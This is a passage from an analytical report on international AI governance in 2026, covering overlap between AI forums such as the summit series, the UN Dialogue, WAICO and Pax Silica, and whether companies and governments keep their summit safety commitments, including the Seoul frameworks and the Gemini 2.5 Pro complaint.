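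The hosts' freedom therefore seems to better explain why the agenda broadened when it did and why follow-up stopped, even on uncontroversial projects, while politics better explains the refusals in Paris and why governments at the New Delhi summit were willing to write so little about danger. A mandate might have forced the French hosts to report on thresholds or admit that they had no proposals, but it would not have produced an agreement.

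### What to look for in Geneva

The host and the American administration both changed between Seoul and Paris, so their effects are hard to separate. Between New Delhi and Geneva, the host changes but President Trump remains in office, which makes the host's effect easier to isolate. The comparison is still imperfect, because the Hugging Face hack and the new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents may have made governments more willing to discuss danger, regardless of the host.

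The projects that nobody opposes will be the most informative test of whether the missing mandate causes drift. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the text that recognised the Trusted AI Commons. If the Geneva declaration does not mention it, great-power politics would be a weak explanation, and the likely cause would be that each host starts afresh. If Switzerland asks the Commons' organisers for a progress report and publishes the answer, that would be evidence that a willing host can provide continuity without a mandate, and the argument for a secretariat would be somewhat weaker.

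How the 2027 summit handles thresholds would test the influence of politics. Switzerland endorsed the plan in Seoul and has made the safe use of AI one of its two priorities for 2027. The drafts may reveal more than the final text. The Council of the European Union circulated drafts of the last two declarations to member states before the summits, and may do so again. If a Swiss draft includes work on thresholds and the adopted text does not, other governments probably objected. If no draft mentions thresholds, the reason is less clear, because Switzerland might have lacked interest or expected Washington to refuse.

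If the agenda has legitimately widened, the concerns that India prioritised should survive at later summits. Hickok and colleagues fear that developing countries' priorities will fade once the summits return to a rich host, and that fewer of their researchers and civil society groups will be able to attend. A Geneva declaration that restored safety and kept the work on access would support the view that the agenda grows as more countries join. If Switzerland replaces access with trust and investment, much as India replaced frontier risk with access, the agenda is changing with each host rather than growing.

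## Does overlap between AI forums do harm

When the hosts widened the summits' agenda after Bletchley, they took up subjects that other forums already dealt with. Schneider (2026), one of the Swiss officials preparing the next summit, promised to try not to "reinvent the wheel and duplicate processes" in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a speech he gave at the New Delhi summit on 20 February. On the summit's sidelines that day, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply chains behind AI, according to Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026).

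Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping bodies and rules on one subject, with none in charge of the rest. Such overlap can waste officials' time and let rival governments avoid each other. It can also give governments an alternative when one forum stalls.

### The forums active in 2026

| Forum | Members | Task | Staff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | None fixed; 90 countries and the EU endorsed the last text | Whatever the host chooses | The host's officials | A declaration at each summit |
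| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | To discuss cooperation on civilian AI | Joint secretariat of UN agencies | Co-chairs' summary |
| AI for Good summit | Open to governments, companies and researchers | To show uses of AI and work on skills and standards | The ITU | Demonstrations, workshops, standards work |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 national leaders, executives and heads of UN agencies | To widen access to AI and strengthen trust in it | The ITU | Calls for action at its first meeting, July 2026 |
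| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | The G7 countries and the EU | To have AI companies report how they manage risk | The OECD runs the reporting | Companies' reports |
| OECD with the Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries at their merger in 2024 | To develop principles, data and research for AI policy | Permanent OECD secretariat | AI principles, a classification of AI incidents |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members | To train people, share technology and support the UN | A secretariat under a council, not yet running | A founding agreement |
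| Pax Silica | 24 or 25 signatories | To secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure | US State Department | Non-binding declarations, some project funding |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 55 countries negotiated it; open to others | To bind governments to principles on AI and human rights | The Council of Europe | A treaty, not yet in force in February 2026 |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU. Its convention is the only entry in the table meant to bind governments on how they treat AI. Schneider, who led the negotiations, says the convention lets countries fit its principles into their own legal traditions.

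The membership figures for the two newest groups are still changing. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories of the Pax Silica declaration, including the EU. ITIF's *Pax Silica timeline* (2026) gives 25, and Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, which probably explains part of the difference.

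A forum with fixed members can also lose track of its own work. The G7 updated the Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026. A month later, G7 leaders adopted nine declarations and did not mention the Hiroshima process in any of them.

### Six weeks in the summer of 2026

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, and had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. Pax Silica held its summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. The UN Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, the same day as the WSIS Forum, the UN's long-running meeting on digital development. The AI for Good summit began a day later. On 16 July governments signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, where China's yearly World AI Conference ran from 17 to 20 July. APEC, a group of Pacific economies, then held three days of digital and AI meetings.

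Together these meetings took up 18 separate days on three continents. Few governments had a place at all of them, so most had a lighter burden than the full schedule. APEC scheduled both a high-level dialogue on digital and AI technologies and a high-level forum on AI for 24 July, which looks hard to justify.

The ITU deliberately created part of the crowding by holding AI for Good back-to-back with the Dialogue in the same Geneva convention centre (*Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July*, 2026). Members of the UN's Scientific Panel were to present their findings at the Dialogue and then speak at AI for Good, whose policy track would build on the Dialogue's work (ITU, 2026). A delegate could attend both on one trip. But the Dialogue's second day, 7 July, was also the first day of AI for Good, and the WSIS Forum was in session throughout, so a government with one official in Geneva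 had to choose among three meetings that day.

The crowded calendar of AI forums didn't keep the public or officials away. AI for Good set a visitor record, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). Ten days later, official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended WAIC in China, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Attendance totals are not much help in judging the burden on small governments, because they can count a member of the public the same as a minister.

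Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN members attended the Dialogue, but the count published after the session was 163 countries. Around 30 governments seem to have sent nobody to a meeting designed for everyone. Some may have lacked the money or staff, and others may not have been interested.

### A test for duplication

Two forums duplicate each other only when they do the same task for largely the same participants and the second adds nothing to the results. Two organisations that train officials in different countries are not duplicates, because closing one would leave its trainees without training. Two forums with the same task and participants may also both be worth keeping if one catches the other's mistakes.

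The last condition is the hardest to apply because almost any meeting produces something. A useful test is to ask what governments would lose if the second forum closed and the first continued unchanged.

### The two scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report and the report of the UN's Scientific Panel seem the most likely to duplicate each other. Both summarise AI research for governments, and Yoshua Bengio leads both.

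| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Leadership | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
| Subject in 2026 | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities | Seven domains, including the economy, human rights, the environment and child safety |
| Governments involved | Those that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, except the United States, nominated advisers | All UN members can question the Panel's work |
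| Staff | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila in Quebec | UN staff within existing budgets |
| Published in 2026 | Second full edition | Preliminary report; full report due in 2027 |

Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among specialists, who found that the two reports had much in common. Both cover disruption to jobs, biological risks, threats to people's autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Both also identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

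They still do not meet the test. The UN Panel reports to many governments that had no part in the Bletchley process, and it covers environmental effects, which the Safety Report has dropped. The Panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, known as sycophancy. It plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different policies work.

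The shared material also has some value. The specialists thought forums were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of these reports. Governments that disagree about what to do can at least start from similar facts. But the agreement between the reports is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, because the same person leads both efforts and they draw on much of the same research. If the reports had different leaders, errors in one would be more likely to show up when compared with the other.

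Having two reports is also useful because neither has a guaranteed future. If one ended, the other could cover some of its topics, though the Panel would need more specialists on frontier systems to replace the Safety Report fully.

This could change in 2027 if the Panel's full report covers frontier risks in as much depth as the Safety Report. Governments would then lose much less by ending the Safety Report, and its supporters would have to defend it on other grounds, such as its speed or its distance from UN politics. A reader could check the overlap by listing the main findings of both reports and marking those that appear in only one.

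### The Global Partnership on AI and the OECD

The overlap between the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD comes closer to duplication, and it ended in a merger. Canada and France led the creation of the partnership, which began work in 2020 to put the OECD's principles on AI into practice. It had written terms of reference, a council of ministers, expert centres in Montreal and Paris, and a secretariat at the OECD. By the end of 2023 it had 28 member countries and the EU, and 22 of those countries also belonged to the OECD.

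The OECD had its own committee and experts working on AI under the same principles as the Global Partnership on AI. In July 2024, the members of both bodies announced in New Delhi that they would combine this work under the Global Partnership's name. The combined partnership had 44 member countries, made up of the OECD's 38 members and six others, including India and Brazil.

The Global Partnership and the OECD had largely the same participants, and their tasks had become very similar, but the Global Partnership may still have added something. Its experts ran practical projects, whereas the OECD concentrated on policy, and it gave a seat to six countries that had none in the OECD. The merger does not prove duplication, since governments may combine two useful bodies to save money or attract members.

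Even so, a mandate and staff did not stop the Global Partnership from working on much the same issues as a neighbouring forum. A written scope helps only when it differs from the scopes of other forums, and somebody has to compare them. Velasco, who argues for giving the summits a niche, says it will need to change as other forums do. She suggests inviting people from those forums, forming partnerships with them and building on their work when planning the agenda.

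The merger was also easier than most would be, because the OECD already housed the Global Partnership's secretariat and most of the governments knew one another from OECD committees. The AI summits, by contrast, have no secretariat to merge with the UN's, and the United States takes part in them more willingly than in the Dialogue.

### WAICO and Pax Silica

China and the United States have each founded an AI group that the other has not joined. Premier Li Qiang proposed China's group, WAICO, in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement a year later at a ceremony that the UN Secretary-General attended (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more soon joined, among them Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for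 Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China.

Unlike the summits, WAICO has a council of members that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The council can also admit observers and create working groups. WAICO's priorities are to build skills and widen access to AI in developing countries, match suppliers of AI with those who need it, and help the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact.

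The organisation is taking time to set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement only on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify, that there were now 38 founding members, and that China would keep working to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). A treaty gives an organisation a firmer base than a summit declaration does, but it takes governments months to ratify.

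Pax Silica resembles the AI summits more closely, since its texts are non-binding and it has no staff of its own. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories and gained ten more at its June summit, including the EU, Germany, Chile and Kazakhstan. At that summit, 35 governments also signed a separate text on AI in which they said they wanted an approach "that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*.

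Pax Silica has money, though not much for its ambitions. The State Department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million for a system that would speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals by verifying where they come from. The pilot would run at Panama's ports and customs. Bean defends Pax Silica but lists complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since Canada and Mexico are outside. Several specialists in Tanner and colleagues' discussion could not see what it offered without a public roadmap.

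In November ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Eight of the ten are among the sixteen that Velasco and colleagues proposed as a core group for the summits. They include Britain, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, all past or future summit hosts. Washington has therefore assembled a small group on advanced AI from many of the same governments, but without China.

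WAICO and Pax Silica are clearly not duplicates, because their tasks and members differ. But the test for duplication detects only waste, so it would miss any harm from rivalry between them. Some specialists feared that the two groups together would make people see AI governance as a contest between two camps. If governments then stopped bringing hard problems to forums that include both powers, the harm would be much greater than the cost of some extra travel.

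The division isn't complete. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June, and its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kazakhstan also has a place on the AI for Good Global Commission. A country of its size may get better terms from both powers by belonging to both groups, and a single world organisation for AI would remove that advantage.

According to SESEC's list, ten of WAICO's 29 original signatories and three of its eight later members are African, which does not support the same discussion's description of WAICO as having few African participants. No Western power has joined, and the specialists were probably right that the signing ceremony produced few clear promises.

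WAICO is more likely than Pax Silica to duplicate the UN's work. Governments at the UN Dialogue are already most interested in training and access, and UN bodies have hundreds of capacity-building initiatives. Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that Chinese officials called the organisation a "useful supplement" to the UN when China proposed it. All of WAICO's listed members belong to the UN, so the first two conditions of the test are nearly met.

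The answer then depends on whether WAICO's members receive training, computing power or technology that they would not have received otherwise. Some specialists thought China had so far helped other countries build capacity more by releasing open-source models than through diplomatic promises, and those models would be available without WAICO. SESEC also leaves open whether the organisation will encourage real variety or lead members to adopt Chinese standards. Adopting them would count as a result, but perhaps not one that all the members wanted.

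### The argument over centralising

Robert Keohane and David Victor defended overlapping institutions in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They argued that a loosely connected set of bodies, which they called a regime complex, can suit a problem better than one comprehensive regime when governments have different interests and are unsure what will work. A few willing countries can go ahead without waiting for the rest, and can change their rules without reopening every other agreement. Keohane and Victor did not endorse every regime complex, and proposed judging them by criteria including coherence, accountability and fairness.

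Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered the same choice for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body could have more political weight, cut duplicated work and make it easier for poorer countries to take part, since they would not have to divide their people and money among many institutions. But it might be slow to create and slow to adapt, and they warned that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether the separate bodies began to organise themselves.

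The two works differ less than their reputations suggest, because in both, whether overlap does harm depends on how the forums are designed. Events since 2023 offer a rough test of their arguments.

Governments are choosing forums that suit them. The United States sent a senior adviser to the UN Dialogue in July, less than two weeks after hosting dozens of governments in Washington. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel but has also founded its own organisation. This forum shopping can weaken a forum by letting a government leave whenever it dislikes the likely result. But the United States rejects global governance of AI in any forum, so closing Pax Silica would probably not make it more cooperative at the UN. Other countries have chosen forums for different reasons. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their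 access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

The argument that overlapping forums provide insurance has a mixed record. Overlap helped after the Hugging Face hack, because the UN Panel and the Security Council could respond long before the next AI summit. But a second forum provides insurance only if it is willing to do the work, and no other forum seems to have taken over the Seoul plan for risk thresholds.

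Experiments are useful if somebody compares the results, and AI model testing is a good example. The network of safety institutes and the Trusted AI Commons already work on it. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. If these groups test the same model and get different results, they may find errors that a single group would have missed. Without comparison, a company could quote whichever test its model passed. The specialists also thought that China and the United States might split over standards for AI agents, in which case a company could face two sets of requirements.

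Reporting of AI incidents has a similar weakness. If two authorities define an incident differently, nobody can tell from their combined reports whether incidents are becoming more common. California and New York have coordinated their definitions for this reason, and the OECD already has a classification that others could adopt. Agreeing on definitions takes far less effort than merging institutions and would remove much of the harm.

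Schneider compares AI to engines, which governments regulate through thousands of technical, legal and social norms rather than one institution. The comparison supports having many bodies but doesn't really support overlap between them, because the people who certify aircraft and those who license drivers do different jobs. He adds that countries have harmonised the rules for aircraft more than those for cars, which people use locally. Frontier models are more like aircraft, since a company can offer the same model in dozens of countries at once. His analogy therefore supports a fairly strong case for common tests of frontier models and a much weaker one for a common policy on AI in schools.

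### What would have to be counted

Velasco's argument that senior people cannot attend every AI event is plausible, but she gives no figures for how often ministers miss one event because of another. Tanner and colleagues describe the summer's crowded calendar without estimating the harm it did. So far, claims that overlap exhausts governments rest mostly on common sense and the number of events scheduled.

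Organisers' registration records should already contain much of the evidence. For each meeting, organisers could publish how many officials each government sent, their rank and whether they travelled from the capital or worked nearby. Foreign ministries would have to report which invitations they declined and why, and how much staff time and travel money they spent. A fair comparison would follow the same governments over several years, because a fall in attendance could also reflect a change of government or a dull agenda.

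The harm to small delegations is probably the easiest to measure. If governments with one or two delegates in Geneva on 6 July were much more likely than larger delegations to miss the Dialogue's second day, when AI for Good opened, that would be good evidence that the clash did harm. If they stayed at the Dialogue and missed AI for Good, the harm would have been to AI for Good instead. Schneider has promised to work with DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform, two organisations that follow digital policy, to help less well-resourced groups find out what is happening where. This could make it easier to choose between meetings, but a lone delegate still could not attend both at once.

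Measuring the benefits would take more work. Researchers could list the promises, tests and training programmes that each forum produces and ask the people who use them which they would miss. Researchers could also compare the spending and published work of the Global Partnership and the OECD before and after their merger. If the combined body produced as much for less money, the old arrangement was wasteful, but if most of the practical projects disappeared, the savings came at their expense.

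The second UN Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Nearly every UN member has a permanent mission there, whereas some small countries have none in Geneva, where the first Dialogue met in July 2026. If most of the 30 or so governments that missed the Geneva meeting attend in New York, distance and staffing probably kept them away.

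## Are summit promises kept when nobody is charged with checking them

A crowded calendar would matter less if governments and companies reliably kept the promises they make at these meetings, but nobody at the AI summits has the job of checking. The evidence comes from watchdog groups, journalists and a university project in Toronto. The evidence on companies is much better than the evidence on governments, because companies promised to publish a document and anyone can check whether they did.

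### The companies' promise in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit. The UK government's list of signatories included most of the leading American developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a written policy on severe risks that states what the company tests its models for, which results would be too dangerous to accept, and what it will do if a model produces them.

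AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered promises. The companies agreed to assess risks before releasing a model, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or release the model. They also agreed to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in assessing their models.

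The promises are large, but they give the companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. Only the framework had a deadline. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they did not name anyone to do this.

### How many published a framework

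The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked all sixteen companies when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025 and found that ten had not publicly met every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The ITU, citing the group's tracker, divides the ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short. Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published a document, xAI's only in draft.

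Four more companies signed later, and officials were still adding names to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) three days before the deadline. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six that had published nothing: Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and Minimax. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

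Zhipu and the French company Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the Paris summit that was their deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out much of what it had promised in Seoul. In METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, nine have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories have frameworks with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count slightly understates compliance, because the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk.

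The most detailed scoring comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that studies risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each of the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the twelve could have scored much higher using existing practices.

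The companies lost many of these marks because their frameworks were vague. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, since they tended to use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Many wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. Seven scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept such commitments, which is a worse problem than a low score. The researchers assessed the frameworks rather than the companies' conduct, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

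The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts, who assigned letter grades in the areas they knew. The table shows the results for safety frameworks.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
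| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Yes | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Zhipu, which signed, has the same grade as Alibaba, which did not, and so do Mistral and DeepSeek. Signing seems to have made no difference for companies that published nothing.

The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The outside experts provide some protection against bias. But the institute took its indicators for frameworks and some of the evidence from SaferAI, so its grades are not an independent check on SaferAI's scores.

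### How the pause promises changed

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks since publishing them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. Five of these are numbered 3.0 or higher and date from February 2026 onwards. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its commitments has to decide which version to check against.

Some of the changes loosened the most demanding part of the promise. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell short. In version 3.0 it replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause commitments. In an earlier sign of this, TIME reported in July 2025 that SaferAI had given both Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower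 scores than in October 2024.

It is arguable whether these changes break the Seoul promise, and nobody has the authority to decide. The companies said they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and they made no exception for what rivals might do. They also reserved the right to change their approach, "given the evolving state of the science", but that exception seems a poor fit for a competitor's behaviour. Anthropic could reply that it published the change, as the text requires.

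### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) pointed out that this seemed to go back on promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit. Google published a short document with a brief section on safety tests on 16 April, then added 17 pages on specific tests on 28 April. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

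On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised their open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories. The letter relies mainly on paragraph VIII, the promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat any model open to the public as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say who tested each model and when.

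Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and others. "Gemini 2.5 is no exception," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). In April, after Google had opened the model to all its free users, a Google executive defended the missing report by saying that the release was experimental and that the company had already run safety tests.

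Google also gave TIME the names of its outside testers, which included the institute and the firm Apollo Research. But it said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

The parliamentarians' case is weaker on the timing of Google's reporting and on outside testing. Google had promised to report publicly on its models, but the Seoul text does not define "deploy" or set a deadline for reporting after a release. It also requires companies to consider outside tests only "as appropriate", so testing by the institute after the release may not be a breach. The case is stronger on the secrecy about testers, because Google took five months to provide the explanation called for in paragraph VIII, and provided it to a magazine.

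The British government was well placed to judge, since it had helped to broker the commitments and the institute is part of it. In July 2025 an MP asked for its assessment of Google's compliance over the model. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussions with all major developers. She also welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether Google had complied (reprinted in Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). The institute has, however, published advice on how to write a framework (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*).

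Other companies behaved similarly to Google. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, and xAI had still not published one for Grok 4 the month after the model's release. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. Outside complaints can be useful, but they tend to reach the companies that are nearest and most sensitive to criticism.

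### How researchers in Toronto score governments

For governments, the most developed method belongs to the G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto. After each G7 or G20 summit, they choose some of the leaders' commitments, define the important words in each, and look for evidence of what every member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The groups then average the scores and convert them to a percentage:

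percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A member that complies only partly counts as 50%. If fifteen of twenty members complied fully and five partly, the average score would be 0.75, which the group would report as 87.5%.

The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024) includes G20 leaders' commitment to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". A member got +1 for doing both, 0 for promoting cooperation but not discussions on governance, and −1 for doing neither. Verbal affirmation could count as action.

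Argentina scored +1. In September 2023 it helped organise a seminar on web accessibility and AI, where officials discussed the need for regulation, and in October it held a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024, and in May Argentina joined a group of countries that support the G7's Hiroshima process. All twenty members scored +1 on this kind of evidence, so the G20 scored 100%.

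The G7 does less well on a broader set of promises. Scott, in *G7 France*, reports average compliance of 74% for the 22 assessed commitments on digital matters, against 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. Britain scores highest, at 90%, and Italy lowest, at 51%. The gap between 74% and 78% is probably too small to mean much. The 74% average is also hard to reconcile with Scott's other figures, since the eight members' scores average about 77% and the lowest yearly score is 72%, while other years scored more than 90%. G7 governments seem to keep their digital promises about as often as their other ones.

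These averages also depend on which commitments are assessed. The G20 group assessed only nine from the New Delhi summit. According to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, digital promises made up 47% of the total in the G7 leaders' 2025 declarations, but the score for that year, 83% by December, covers six of them.

### Reports from Hiroshima and Hamburg

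Two other sets of AI promises have a follow-up arrangement of their own. In both, the people who made the promise write the report.

The G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process, named after that year's G7 summit. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire on how they manage risk in seven areas, including security and incident handling. The OECD publishes every answer in full and released a comparison of the answers in September 2025. Checking whether the answers are true is largely left to outside readers, who cannot see inside the companies.

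Of the six companies from G7 countries in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have filed a report. Meta, xAI and Mistral have not. The three that reported also have the best grades for their own frameworks, so the scheme gathers most information about the companies that already disclose the most. The reporting framework's update in May 2026 came only weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the reports it counted date from 2025, so any effect of the update would appear in later filings. The first thing to look for is a report from Meta, xAI or Mistral, because a better questionnaire achieves little if the same companies don't answer it.

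Governments, companies, international organisations and civil society groups launched the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the Sustainable Development Goals in 2025, and nearly 60 partners now support it. A year later they published a first review of their progress, the Implementation Snapshot 2026. According to BMZ Digital's *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs* (2026), the partners reported training more than 256,000 people in AI skills, reaching 270,000 children in a vaccination campaign that used AI, and deploying open-source models for 61 African languages.

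These would be good results, and a stock-taking within a year is more than any AI summit has managed. But the figures come from the partners, and the announcement gives only combined totals. It doesn't name an outside checker or the partners that sent nothing. One large company could have trained most of the 256,000 people while several governments did very little. It would take almost no effort to add a list of all the partners, with a blank beside each one that did not report.

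### When full marks mean little

Even a perfect compliance score, like the G20's on AI, can reveal little, because governments may simply be promising what they would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were replying to scholars who had noticed that governments keep most of their treaty promises and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think.

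They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper an agreement is, the more a government can gain by cheating, and the stronger the threat of punishment must be to prevent it.

Ranking governments by compliance can place one whose promise changed nothing above one whose promise may have led to extra spending. Suppose two governments each already plan to spend £50 million on testing AI models. The first promises £50 million and spends it, so it complies fully without spending more than it had planned. The second promises £100 million and spends £80 million, so it complies only partly, although its promise may have produced £30 million of extra testing.

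The G20's AI commitment was extremely shallow. A government would almost have had to avoid international meetings on AI to break it.

The record of the Seoul companies fits the theory fairly well. Twelve of the twenty kept the easy promise to publish a document. Halting a profitable model is expensive, and the leading companies have since loosened their promise to do so. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The companies themselves now treat such a promise as worth making only if someone checks that it is kept. A less charitable reading is that they do not expect anyone to meet their condition.

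Low scores can also mislead. SaferAI's median score of 18% measures the frameworks against practice in aviation and nuclear power, a standard the companies never promised in Seoul to meet. The score is good evidence that the frameworks are weak, but much weaker evidence that the companies broke their promises.

Shallow promises also have some value because governments can build on them later, as the EU did with its code of practice. Companies that sign the code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a framework. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Regulators outside the summits are therefore now responsible for checking part of the Seoul promise. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California, and a company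 that writes a vague framework gives regulators less to enforce.

### Did the summits cause any of this

Even when a participant keeps a demanding promise, the summit may not be the reason. Anthropic published its first safety framework eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had theirs before it opened, so it would be a mistake to count these three as successes for Seoul.

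Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in early February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. They may have been planning to do so anyway, but it is unlikely that all three independently chose the same fortnight. Their timing is the best evidence that a summit promise changed what companies did. That promise had a deadline and a publicly visible result.

To properly measure the effect of signing, a researcher would record what signatories and similar companies that did not sign were doing before May 2024, then compare how much each group had changed by the Paris deadline. Any extra change among the signatories would be the effect. The comparison should stop soon after the deadline, because the new laws in California and the EU give companies another reason to publish.

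The available companies are a poor test of whether signing works, because a company's home country may explain more than its signature. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and have published nothing, but three other Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax, signed and published nothing either. Of the seventeen signatories from elsewhere, twelve published.

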